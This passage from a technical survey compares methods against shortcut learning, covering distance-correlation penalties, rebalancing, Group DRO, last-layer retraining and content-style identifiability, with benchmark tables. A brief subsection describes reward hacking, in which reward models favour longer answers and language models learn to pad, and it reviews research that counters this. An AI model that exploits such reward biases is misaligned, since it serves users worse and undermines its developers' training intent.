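Kavak and colleagues return to independence within each class and apply the penalty to the prediction rather than to a code. Their method, DISCO, extends distance correlation so that it compares images with similar labels:

1. Choose a reference image i and give every image in the batch a weight that falls as its label moves away from the label of i. The weights sum to 1.
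2. Take the table of distances between predictions and the table of distances between style attributes, and centre both using these weights.
3. Compute the distance correlation from the centred tables, again with the weights.
4. Repeat for other reference images and average the results.
5. Add λ times the average to the training loss.

If the label is a digit and the weights fall off sharply, only other threes get any weight for an image of a three, so the penalty is an average of the distance correlations within the classes. Weights that fall off gradually matter when the label is continuous, such as an object's height in the picture, because there may be no two images with exactly the same label. The same formula covers several style attributes at once, whether categorical or numeric.

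The method needs a lot of memory because of centring. Ordinary distance correlation centres one n × n table of distances for a batch of n images. In this method, each reference image has its own weights and therefore needs its own centred table, so computing all the tables at once requires storing n³ numbers. For a batch of 1,024 images, that is about 1.07 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, for a single variable and before any gradients.

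The faster version, sDISCO, never builds these tables. Let aₖₗ and bₖₗ be the uncentred distances between images k and l, and let wₖ be the weights for one reference image. Multiplying out the centred tables gives the squared distance covariance as

Σₖₗ wₖwₗaₖₗbₖₗ + (Σₖₗ wₖwₗaₖₗ)(Σₖₗ wₖwₗbₖₗ) − 2 Σₖ wₖ(Σₗ wₗaₖₗ)(Σₗ wₗbₖₗ).

For the four images used earlier to illustrate distance correlation, with identical codes and equal weights, this is 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 · 0.25 = 0.25, the same as before. Multiplying n × n matrices gives each sum for all reference images at once, so the largest object in memory has n² numbers, about four megabytes for a batch of 1,024. The number of multiplications grows as n³, but graphics cards do them quickly.

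On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the naive version ran out of memory at a batch size of 1,024. At that size, sDISCO took 29.1 seconds per pass through the data, about the same as a method that trains on the worst group without any dependence penalty. Another version, DISCOₘ, saves memory by using only a fifth of the images as reference points, but it ran out at a batch size of 768, smaller than the size at which the naive version did. The memory calculation doesn't explain this result.

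Kavak and colleagues tested both on six datasets. Two of these, dSprites and Blob, are computer-generated. In dSprites, the network predicts a quantity that determines a shape's vertical position, and the shape's horizontal position is correlated with that quantity. In Blob, it predicts the brightness of one spot, and a second spot varies with that brightness. YaleB pairs the direction of a face with the direction of the light, and FairFace pairs labelled sex with skin tone. In their version of Waterbirds, 90% of birds have the matching background. In MNLI, the network predicts whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the style attribute is negation words such as "never".

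The generated datasets are scored by the share of variance explained, the photographs by accuracy averaged over classes, and MNLI by worst-group accuracy. All the test sets except MNLI's are balanced. "Unbiased training" means the same network trained on data without the correlation.

| Dataset | ERM | DISCOₘ | sDISCO | Best competing method | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.417 | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.606 (CIRCE) | 0.757 |
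| Blob | 0.281 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.748 (CIRCE) | 0.889 |
| YaleB | 0.607 | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.708 (HSCIC) | 0.976 |
| FairFace | 0.744 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.846 (adversary) | 0.904 |
| Waterbirds | 0.730 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.894 (CIRCE) | 0.908 |
| MNLI | 0.616 | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.755 (worst-group training) | – |

HSCIC is a conditional version of HSIC, and CIRCE is a related measure that takes less compute. DISCO clearly scored best on dSprites and YaleB. Its leads on Blob and MNLI were smaller than the variation between runs, and on Waterbirds it scored two points below CIRCE. Kavak and colleagues suggest that CIRCE did well there because they tried 125 combinations of settings for it and 36 for DISCO. But CIRCE had the same tuning advantage on the datasets where it did worse than DISCO, including YaleB, where it scored only 0.681.

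No method matched unbiased training. On YaleB, DISCOₘ recovered about half of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. On Waterbirds, sDISCO recovered about four fifths and CIRCE about nine tenths. These figures also depend on using a balanced validation set to choose settings for every dataset except MNLI, where settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy.

Several competing methods also penalise dependence within classes, so the scores differ partly because the methods estimate that dependence differently. On MNLI, a within-class MMD penalty scored 0.627, barely above ERM, and the adversary scored 0.356, well below ERM.

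The original code for sDISCO computed the penalty incorrectly, an error Kavak and colleagues found while reworking their proofs. When they repeated the experiments with the corrected code, the score rose from 0.619 to 0.687 on dSprites and from 0.694 to 0.770 on YaleB. It fell from 0.788 to 0.751 on Blob, where the faulty penalty had the highest score of any method. A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a penalty measures what it is meant to measure.

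Because the researchers drew the dSprites images themselves, they could also test invariant prediction directly by moving a shape sideways and measuring how far the prediction changed. The average change was 0.058 for sDISCO, 0.064 for both HSCIC and CIRCE, and 0.084 for the adversary. The target's standard deviation was 0.2, so all four methods' predictions still depended somewhat on horizontal position. The methods differed more in how well their predictions followed the target when the researchers changed it. sDISCO explained 72% of the variance, HSCIC 60%, CIRCE 59% and the adversary 48%. HSCIC and CIRCE suppressed the shortcut almost as well as sDISCO but lost more of the content.

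### Answer length in reward models

The same problem arises in language models. Developers train a *reward model* to score answers, using pairs of answers from which people have chosen the better one. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. People tend to choose longer answers, so the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model then learns to pad its answers. Length corresponds to ink colour here, and whether people chose the answer corresponds to the digit.

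In *ODIN*, Lichang Chen and colleagues (2024) split the reward into two parts whose sum has to predict people's choices. They train one part to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discard the length part before training the language model. They report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. But zero correlation is weaker than independence. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words get rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length determines the reward.

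*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Chaoqi Wang et al., 2025) sorts answers into bins by length and penalises the MMD between the rewards in different bins, a measure that would detect this pattern. One version of the penalty compares all answers. Another is within-class, comparing chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

Whether the marginal or the within-class penalty is better depends on why people prefer long answers. Suppose half of all answers are long, and people choose 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones. A reward independent of length can match at most 90% of these choices, by the same argument that gave 55% for the digits. If people choose long answers because those answers contain more of what they asked for, the marginal penalty discards useful information, and the within-class penalty is better.

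If people reward length itself, the recorded choices already contain the bias. A within-class penalty treats those choices as correct, so it allows the reward to favour long answers as much as people did. Marginal independence is then easier to defend, for the same reason as in fairness applications with biased labels. Both explanations would produce the same 60% and 40%, so telling them apart would require varying length while holding the substance of the answer fixed, and seeing whether people's choices change.

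## Penalties compared with rebalancing the data

Rebalancing uses the same style labels as a dependence penalty but takes hardly any extra computation, so a penalty is worth using only if it achieves something that rebalancing doesn't. Müller and Berens tested this in February 2026 by training networks with rebalancing alone, with each of four penalties alone, and with each penalty on rebalanced data.

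### Digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans

Their digits, described earlier, pair low digits with thin strokes and high digits with thick ones. On the chest X-rays, the network had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the style attribute was the patient's sex. On the retinal scans, it had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the style attribute was a synthetic filter that suppressed a narrow band of spatial frequencies to imitate scanner noise.

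In all three training sets, 95% of images followed the usual pairing, and both values of each attribute were about equally common. Müller and Berens trained five networks per method on different splits of the data and kept the version of each with the lowest validation loss. They tested the networks on each dataset's original test set, a balanced one and an inverted one. The original test sets don't have the 95% correlation, and the original retinal scans have no filter.

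On the digits, every method had an AUROC of 96–99% on the original test and 95–98% on the balanced one. On the X-rays, ERM scored 79% on both, while rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation with rebalancing all scored 88%. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy even when nobody had reversed the correlation. The inverted test separates the methods most clearly:

| AUROC on the inverted test | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
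|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| MINE | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 97% |
| Adversary | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96% | 72% | 92% |
| MMD | 91% | 49% | 82% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97% | 77% | 93% |

Rebalancing alone comes within one point of the best score on the digits and the X-rays. It is eight points behind on the retinal scans, but its standard deviation there is nine points, and the full test set has only 500 scans from 225 patients. Adding a penalty to rebalancing therefore brought little or no reliable gain in stable accuracy.

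### What remains in the content code

The penalties made a much larger difference to the codes. Müller and Berens used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the style attribute from the content code on balanced test data, where a clean code gives about 50%:

| Style predicted from the content code | Stroke width | Patient's sex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
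| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| Adversary | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing and MINE have almost the same AUROC on the inverted test, but a classifier could recover the patient's sex from the rebalanced network's code with 67% accuracy and from MINE's with 52%. Someone who needs only a disease classifier therefore has little reason to prefer MINE, but there is good reason to use it if other classifiers will be trained on the same code, because they could otherwise pick up the patient's sex again.

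MMD with rebalancing has the worst figures in the table for stroke width and the filter. The form of MMD that Müller and Berens used misses dependence between the codes, and a network can minimise it by putting the same information in both. The style codes show signs of this duplication. With MMD and rebalancing, the classifier could also detect drusen from the retinal scans' style code with 80% accuracy, compared with 51% for distance correlation with rebalancing. MMD with rebalancing has a good AUROC of 93–97% on digits and scans, probably because of the rebalancing.

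This result is therefore weak evidence about MMD between the content codes of different style groups, which Makar and colleagues used with some success. It does show that a penalty can do harm, since on the X-rays MMD alone lowered the AUROC on the original test from 79% to 74%. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) describes a related problem, in which regularisation against shortcuts also suppresses causal features.

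### How strong the correlation has to be

Müller and Berens also varied the share of training images with the usual pairing from 70% to 98%, and again tested on inverted data. When that share was 85% or lower, no method did much better than ERM on the digits. At 95%, most gained 5–10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25–30. On the retinal scans, gains began at around 90–93% and reached 40–50 points at 98%.

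On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%. This may be because pleural effusion is harder to recognise than a digit. When the image leaves doubt about the disease, the patient's sex adds information during training, so even a perfect learner would use it at a weak correlation. With clear digits, the network would learn stroke width only if stroke width is much easier to learn than shape and almost always predicts the digit correctly.

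On the X-rays, the adversary without rebalancing deteriorated when more than 90% of images followed the usual pairing of label and style, whereas the adversary with rebalancing stayed stable up to 98%. This fits the conflict between marginal independence and accuracy. If a share c of images follows the usual pairing, a classifier whose predictions are marginally independent of style can be right on at most 1.5 − c of the training images. This limit falls from 80% at c = 0.7 to 52% at c = 0.98.

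Anyone deciding whether to use a penalty should therefore measure the correlation first. It is below 95% for many style attributes, but Müller and Berens point to a COVID dataset in which almost all positive X-rays came from a single source.

### Why distance correlation needed rebalancing

On data with a 95% correlation, two correct codes have a distance correlation of 0.9. Rebalancing the data reduces this to 0, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the classification loss. On the X-rays, rebalancing raised the penalised network's AUROC on the inverted test from 49% to 85%. It also cut the passes through the data needed for convergence from 19 to 2.

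Without rebalancing, however, the X-ray network apparently failed because its penalty was too weak to remove the shortcut, not because the penalty enforced independence. A classifier that satisfies marginal independence does well on the rare combinations and badly on the common ones, as Funke and colleagues' network did on CelebA. The X-ray network did the opposite, and its results were close to those of ERM.

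The theory can still explain this indirectly. If a strong penalty raises a correct classifier's loss on data with the training correlation, choosing settings by that loss favours a weak penalty. Müller and colleagues compared MINE, distance correlation and an adversary on digits and chest X-rays in a 2024 pilot study, and chose weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for distance correlation on the two datasets.

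### Why MINE worked without it

MINE also penalises marginal dependence, and two correct codes share 0.71 bits of information at this correlation. By the same argument, it should have needed rebalancing, but without rebalancing it was among the best methods on all three datasets. The pilot also found a large benefit on the digits, so the result is probably not a fluke, although both studies come from largely the same researchers and use the same small encoder for the digits.

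MINE did not succeed by making the codes independent. At a 95% correlation, no classifier using a content code that is independent of style can exceed 76.3% accuracy on balanced data. The nearest-neighbour classifier reached 90% on MINE's content code for the digits and 91% for the retinal scans, so the two codes must still have been strongly dependent on each other in the training data. It is unclear why training stopped at codes that kept the content and lost the style.

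One explanation is the finite weight λ. Mutual information has a property that makes a moderate weight harmless. Let H₁ be the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the content code is known, and H₂ the uncertainty about stroke width that remains once the style code is known. For any encoder,

I(z₁; z₂) + H₁ + H₂ ≥ I(digit; stroke width).

The encoder can therefore reduce the mutual information of the codes below that of the attributes only by losing at least as much information about the attributes. Müller and Berens's classification loss is the average of the two classifiers' losses, so it is at least (H₁ + H₂)/2. Each unit of mutual information removed below the attributes' level lowers the weighted penalty by λ but raises the minimum classification loss by at least ½. If λ is below ½, the total loss is lowest only when both codes identify their attributes perfectly and share nothing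 beyond what the attributes share. The content code is then clean, even though the penalty is marginal and the data are correlated.

The penalty is still larger for the shortcut than for correct codes. With λ = 0.5 and both losses in natural-logarithm units, two correct codes have a total loss of 0.5 · 0.49 ≈ 0.25. If both codes contain only the stroke width, the mutual information is 0.69 and the digit loss is 0.20, so the total is 0.5 · 0.69 + 0.5 · 0.20 ≈ 0.45.

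The pilot's weights for MINE were 0.55 and 0.5. These are close to this limit if the pilot averaged the two losses in the same way, and well below it if the pilot added them. The argument assumes that the penalty is the exact mutual information and that each image determines both attributes. X-rays don't meet the second condition, so the argument is only a rough guide for them.

Distance correlation has no such guarantee, because an encoder can lower it without removing any information. Suppose the content code stores the digit as ±1, and the encoder adds a second number, ±3, for whether the writing slants left or right. If slant is unrelated to digit and style, the mutual information with a correct style code stays at 0.71 bits, but the distance correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.42. If the first number is the stroke width instead of the digit, the distance correlation is 0.47, about half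 the 0.90 for two correct codes without slant. Müller and Berens don't report whether their networks did anything like this.

MINE left almost no style in the content code, so its estimator must have been good enough to detect the shortcut. A poor estimator would have missed the style, as the adversary did. This is evidence against another possible explanation for MINE's success, that its estimate was loose. MINE estimates a lower bound, and an estimate that is too low acts like a smaller λ.

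That suggests the estimator's extra training may explain MINE's advantage over the adversary. It explains the advantage over distance correlation less well, since distance correlation has no second network to train. Longer training could still have helped the encoder itself. MINE needed 4,451 passes through the digits, compared with 536 for distance correlation, although MINE's count includes the estimator's updates.

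Model selection is another possible explanation. Müller and Berens chose hyperparameters separately for each dataset and method, and picked the final networks by validation loss. Selecting by validation loss can favour a good compromise for one penalty and a setting that leaves another penalty nearly inactive.

The benchmark doesn't test these explanations separately, because it has no run of MINE with fewer estimator updates, no distance-correlation run of matched length, and no comparison across values of λ. Rebalancing didn't improve MINE, as expected if correct codes already had the lowest loss, but the other explanations would lead to the same result. A more informative experiment would raise λ step by step and measure the dependence between the codes on the training data. If the argument about λ is right, the dependence for the digits should stay near 0.71 bits when λ is small, and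 accuracy should begin to fall when λ is somewhat above 0.5.

Until then, MINE's results show that a marginal penalty can work on strongly correlated data, but not that marginal independence is the right condition. MINE is also slow. On the retinal scans it took 76 minutes to converge. Distance correlation with rebalancing achieved much the same result in 10 minutes, and rebalancing alone took 6. The difference was far larger on the digits, where distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes.

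### Training on the worst group

Müller and Berens compared penalties only with rebalancing and ERM. Two other methods also use style labels but don't measure dependence at all.

*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds in 2019. It minimises the highest average loss of any group. In practice, each group has a weight, and each training step works as follows:

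1. Compute the average loss of every group in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose the four groups of red and green digits start with equal weights, the two common groups each have a loss of 0.05, and the two rare ones each have a loss of 3. With η = 0.1, the rare groups together have 95% of the weight after ten such steps. As the network learns to classify the rare groups, their loss falls and the weights shift back. Rebalancing keeps every group at 25% however well the network classifies it.

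Group DRO also avoids the problem that within-class independence has when the green digits are too pale to read. It gives the green digits more weight, but errors on the legible red ones don't lower its loss.

In the comparison by Kavak and colleagues, Group DRO came close to DISCO on MNLI, but on each of the other five datasets at least one competing penalty or adversary matched or beat Group DRO. Penalties have an advantage on the two computer-generated datasets among these five because the style attribute is a number, which someone has to divide into bins before Group DRO can use it.

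The choice of groups matters even for categorical attributes. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested Group DRO and resampling with different groupings of the data, using digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy, while others reduced it below the level of ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed an even simpler method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

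1. Train a network with ERM on the correlated data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Draw a small dataset in which every group is equally common.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the frozen representation of these images.

DFR relies on the ERM network having learned the content as well as the style. If the only problem is that the last layer gives the style too much weight, a new last layer can correct it. DFR doesn't remove any style from the representation, so it can provide stable accuracy but not a content code that is free of style.

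Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared these methods with ERM, using the same optimiser for all of them. UrbanCars, one of the datasets, contains two shortcuts. In another, of cats and dogs, Alavi added four shortcuts to each image: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
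| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | 0.0% | 34.4% | 43.6% |

DFR did better than Group DRO on all four, although it retrains only one layer. But Group DRO did better on one version of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with correlated backgrounds, by 80.1% to 71.9%.

The low scores for cats and dogs have two likely causes. The rarest groups are almost empty, and the network, which Alavi trained from scratch, hardly learned to recognise the animals. Retraining only the last layer can't add features that the rest of the network lacks. When Alavi did this on images with randomised shortcuts, which avoid the problem of small groups, worst-group accuracy was 19.0%. Retraining the whole network on such images gave 71.3%.

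In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025), DFR raised worst-group test accuracy on FMoW, a collection of satellite photographs, only from 31.0% to 32.4%. Group DRO didn't improve the validation score, even after an extensive search for settings. DFR's balanced images came from the training set, so it had no extra data. In another of the paper's experiments, penalizing the squares of the last layer's weights instead of their absolute values lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 73.0%.

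DFR is sensitive to such choices because it learns from few images. The thousand red and green digits yield a balanced set of only 100, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 numbers as input. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that a few minority examples don't represent the variety within their group, and that giving them more weight doesn't change that. This objection applies to rebalancing and Group DRO. It also applies to penalties, because they have to estimate dependence from the same minority examples.

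The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested these methods with little data and with validation images that had the same strong correlation as the training images. Under those conditions, Group DRO usually beat DFR, the reverse of Alavi's result, but took far more passes through the data. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, added generated images to the training data. The validation data had so few minority examples that choosing settings became unreliable, and choosing λ for a dependence penalty would be just as unreliable.

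None of these comparisons directly tests DFR against a well-tuned within-class penalty. Their Waterbirds scores aren't comparable either, because Kavak and colleagues averaged accuracy over classes, while Alavi reported accuracy on the worst group. On present evidence, rebalancing or DFR is the better first choice for someone who has labels for one categorical attribute and wants only stable accuracy. A penalty is easier to justify when the code itself has to be free of the attribute or when the attribute is numerical.

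### Removing one shortcut when there are several

All these methods act on attributes that someone has labelled. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that mitigating one shortcut can increase reliance on others. To study this, they built UrbanCars, a set of pictures labelled by type of car, in which both the background and a second object are correlated with the label. They measured how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual for the label, when only the object is, and when both are.

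*Just Train Twice* trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the images the network misclassified. In Alavi's experiments on UrbanCars, this closed the gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model in which each feature casts a vote. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p, logistic regression gives it a vote of ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the content agrees with the recorded label 80% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their votes are 1.4, 2.9 and 2.2. The table gives the total for images whose content indicates the right label, and the classifier is right when the total is positive:

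| | Both shortcuts active | Watermark removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and watermark | 6.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Unusual watermark only | 2.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Unusual background only | 0.6 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Both unusual | −3.8 | −1.6 | 1.4 |

Before the change, the watermark and the content together outweighed an unusual background. Without the watermark, the classifier gets those images wrong, even though the background's contribution is still 2.9. A wider accuracy gap therefore doesn't prove that a network relies more on the remaining shortcut, because it may only have lost a second shortcut that happened to favor the correct label. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers the total for the worst combination.

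Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds where the background had a 95% correlation with the label and a watermark had a 90% correlation. He removed shortcuts by randomising them in the training images. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses were larger with cats and dogs. When he removed a shortcut that supported the right answer and left a misleading one in place, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

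These experiments edited images rather than penalising dependence. A penalty that removes one shortcut's influence on the prediction should have the same effect, but one that only reduces that influence may do less damage. In Alavi's simulations, editing only half of the training images produced 35% of the predicted losses.

Penalising or balancing all known attributes at once avoids the problem in principle, but group methods soon have too few examples. If two style attributes each follow the usual pairing in 95% of threes, independently of each other, then 500 threes include on average 1.25 that are unusual in both. With a third such attribute, an average of 0.06 are unusual in all three. A within-class penalty on each attribute separately still has an average of 25 exceptions per attribute to learn from. A prediction can be independent of each attribute separately and still depend on their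 combination, but Kavak and colleagues' method can also measure dependence on several attributes together.

Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another cue once a penalty suppresses the first, but their benchmark doesn't address this because it has one known shortcut per dataset. A worst-group score computed from the labelled attribute can't detect such a switch, since it averages over all unrecorded attributes.

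## Separating content from style without style labels

The dependence penalties and group methods described so far require style labels. Without them, a network has only the images and perhaps their class labels or sources, so an assumption about content and style has to replace the missing style labels.

### Independent codes are not unique

Suppose content c and style s are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A network learns two independent codes from which it can reconstruct every image. The codes could be c and s, but they could also be

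u = (c + s) / √2 and v = (c − s) / √2.

Suppose content c and style s are independent and normal with variance 1. Then u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2 are also independent and normal with variance 1. A decoder can recover c and s from u and v, so the reconstructions are equally good. Neither the reconstruction loss nor a dependence penalty therefore favours c and s over u and v, even though u and v each mix content and style in equal parts.

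Other distributions have the same problem. One can convert any two independent continuous factors into normal ones by rank, rotate them as above, and convert them back. The new codes have the same distributions as the original factors, but each code depends on both factors. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, credit Locatello and colleagues (2019) with the general result that unsupervised learning can't identify the separate factors without assumptions built into the model or the data.

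If content c and style s are correlated, a search for independent codes cannot return c and s themselves. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, c and (s − 0.8c) / 0.6 are independent codes, but the second is partly content.

### Every combination, however rare

Wang and Jordan, and later Roth and colleagues (2022), replaced independence with a weaker condition, *independence of supports*. The support of a code is the set of values it can take. Two codes have independent supports if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, however rarely. This is the overlap condition applied to the codes instead of to the label and the style attribute.

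The thousand red and green digits satisfy the condition because all four combinations of digit and color occur, so correct codes incur no penalty even though they share 0.71 bits of information.

A *Hausdorff distance* can measure violations. Pairing every content-code value in the data with every style-code value gives a set of combinations, and the measure is the largest distance from any of them to the nearest pair that occurs in the data. For correct codes with values 0 and 1, all four combinations occur, so the distance is 0. If both codes contain only the ink colour, the combination (0, 1) never occurs and the nearest pair that does is 1 away, so the distance is 1. Distance correlation separates the two cases much less clearly, giving 0.9 for the correct codes and 1 for the ink-colour codes.

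The measure depends entirely on the rarest examples. A batch of 50 images has a 49% chance of missing green threes, red eights or both, and correct codes then score as badly as the shortcut. The measure can also miss a shortcut. If the content code copies the ink colour but gets it wrong in 1% of images of each colour, all four combinations occur and the distance is 0, although the code still predicts the colour with 99% accuracy.

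Independent supports don't make the codes unique either. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, converting them to normal variables, rotating them and converting them back gives mixed codes that fill the same square.

The condition also does not determine which code is content. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, leave that decision to the user. In their main example, an instructor wants to attract students by rewriting a course description. She can change the description's tone but not the subject of the course, so she declares the subject fixed and treats the remaining variation as style.

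### Orthogonal effects on the image

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, replace statistical independence with a condition on derivatives. They assume that the images come from several known domains, such as photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, without style labels or matched images across domains. The domains share content c, which has the same distribution in all of them, while the distribution of style s varies. A smooth, invertible function g produces each image as x = g(c, s).

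An image is a list of pixel values, so a small change in content moves it in some direction in pixel space, and a small change in style moves it in another. The *Jacobian* J_c is the table of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every content variable, and J_s is the same for style. *Content-style differential independence* requires every direction in which content can move the image to be orthogonal to every direction in which style can move it:

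J_sᵀ J_c = 0 at every image.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (c + s, c − s), where c is the content and s is the style. Increasing the content moves the image in the direction (1, 1), and increasing the style moves it in the direction (1, −1). The dot product of these directions is 1 − 1 = 0, so the condition holds. It holds no matter how strongly c and s are correlated, even though both affect both pixels. An earlier approach instead assumed that content and style affect largely separate parts of the image.

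Coloured digits satisfy the condition for some changes of ink but not others. In a digit drawn in one ink on black, each pixel's value is the amount of ink there multiplied by the ink's colour. Adding a little green to pure red ink changes only the green values, while thickening the strokes changes only the red ones, so the two directions are orthogonal. But making the red ink brighter raises red values, as thickening the strokes does, so these two directions overlap at the edges of the strokes and the true factors violate the condition.

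### Which part of the theorem needs orthogonality

Timilsina and colleagues train a generator to reproduce the distribution of images in every domain, using one distribution of content codes for all domains and a separate distribution of style codes for each. Their theorem has two parts:

1. The learned content code is an invertible function of the true content alone.
2. The learned style code is an invertible function of the true style alone.

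Only the second part needs orthogonality. The first requires the domains to differ enough in style that every set of content–style combinations not defined by content alone has a different probability in at least two domains.

The two-pixel image shows why both requirements matter. The mixed codes u and v give x = (√2u, √2v), which also satisfies orthogonality. But if the average style is 0 in one domain and 2 in another, the average of u differs by √2 between the domains, so u can't be the shared content code.

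Comparing domains doesn't exclude every wrong style code. Suppose the network learns the correct content c but uses t = c + s as its style code. The image is then x = (t, 2c − t), and the generator can reproduce both domains perfectly. A change in content moves the image in the direction (0, 2), and a change in t moves it in the direction (1, −1). The dot product of these directions is −2, so requiring them to be orthogonal excludes this solution.

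For a classifier that uses only the content code, it matters most to keep style out of that code, which comparing domains achieves. Orthogonality keeps content out of the style code, which is useful for generating an image with the same style but different content.

The method needs domains that have the same distribution of content and differ only in style. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the red digits and the green digits are treated as two domains, because threes make up 95% of one and 5% of the other. It doesn't apply to two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia either.

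Timilsina and colleagues also analyse what happens if the true directions are only roughly orthogonal. Let the smallest angle between a content direction and a style direction be at least 90° − ξ. The content code is still correct, but the style code can respond to content by as much as

sin ξ · ‖J_c‖ / σ.

‖J_c‖ is the most that a unit change in true content can move the image, and σ is the least that a unit change in the learned style code can move it. The theorem's statement misplaces part of this fraction, but the proof derives it correctly. If the angle is 85°, sin ξ is 0.087, so with ‖J_c‖ = 10 and σ = 1, a unit change in content can shift the style code by up to 0.87. Even a small departure from 90° can therefore let a lot of content into the style code if part of that code has only a faint effect on the image.

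This result allows the true data-generating process to violate the orthogonality condition slightly. It still assumes that the learned generator is exactly orthogonal, so it does not cover a network that training has failed to make orthogonal.

### The normalised penalty and its random probes

The network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network tries to distinguish them from real ones. Timilsina and colleagues compute the content code and the style code from two lists of random numbers that have some entries in common, so the codes can be dependent. The training loss adds a term that encourages invertible codes and the following penalty, averaged over generated images:

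‖J_sᵀ J_c‖² / (‖J_c‖² · ‖J_s‖² + ε).

In this formula, ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty lies between 0 and 1. For the two-pixel image, it is 0 with the correct codes and (−2)² / (4 · 2) = 0.5 when the style code is c + s. Without the denominator, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the derivatives, much as an encoder can reduce HSIC by shrinking its codes.

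The denominator can also hide overlap between style and content. Suppose one number in the style code moves the image by 10 units, orthogonally to content, and another moves it by 1 unit in almost the same direction as content. If content also moves the image by 1 unit, the penalty is only about 1 / 101 ≈ 0.01. A part of the style code with a relatively small effect on the image can thus overlap almost completely with content while adding little to the penalty, and the bound above is also weakest for such parts.

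Calculating the full Jacobians would be slow. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each needs its own backward pass through the generator. Timilsina and colleagues estimate the penalty with random probes instead:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per pixel value, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the dot product of v with the generated image.
3. Differentiate this single number with respect to both codes in one backward pass, which gives J_cᵀv and J_sᵀv.
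4. Repeat for K probes. The average of the products (J_sᵀv)(J_cᵀv)ᵀ estimates J_sᵀJ_c, and the average squared lengths of J_cᵀv and J_sᵀv estimate the two factors in the denominator.

The estimate of J_sᵀJ_c is correct on average, but its square is too large on average because errors in either direction become positive when squared. With one probe, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the penalty is 1 whatever the codes are. With K normally distributed probes, orthogonal codes get a penalty of roughly 1/K, or about 0.125 for the eight probes used on digits and 0.25 for the four used on faces. This excess depends little on the codes, so training can still push them towards orthogonality, but the raw penalty overstates how much they overlap.

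On animal faces, training took 30.1 hours with this method, 28.3 hours with a GAN that assumes independent codes, and 23.1 hours with a GAN without separate content and style codes.

### Digits in two domains

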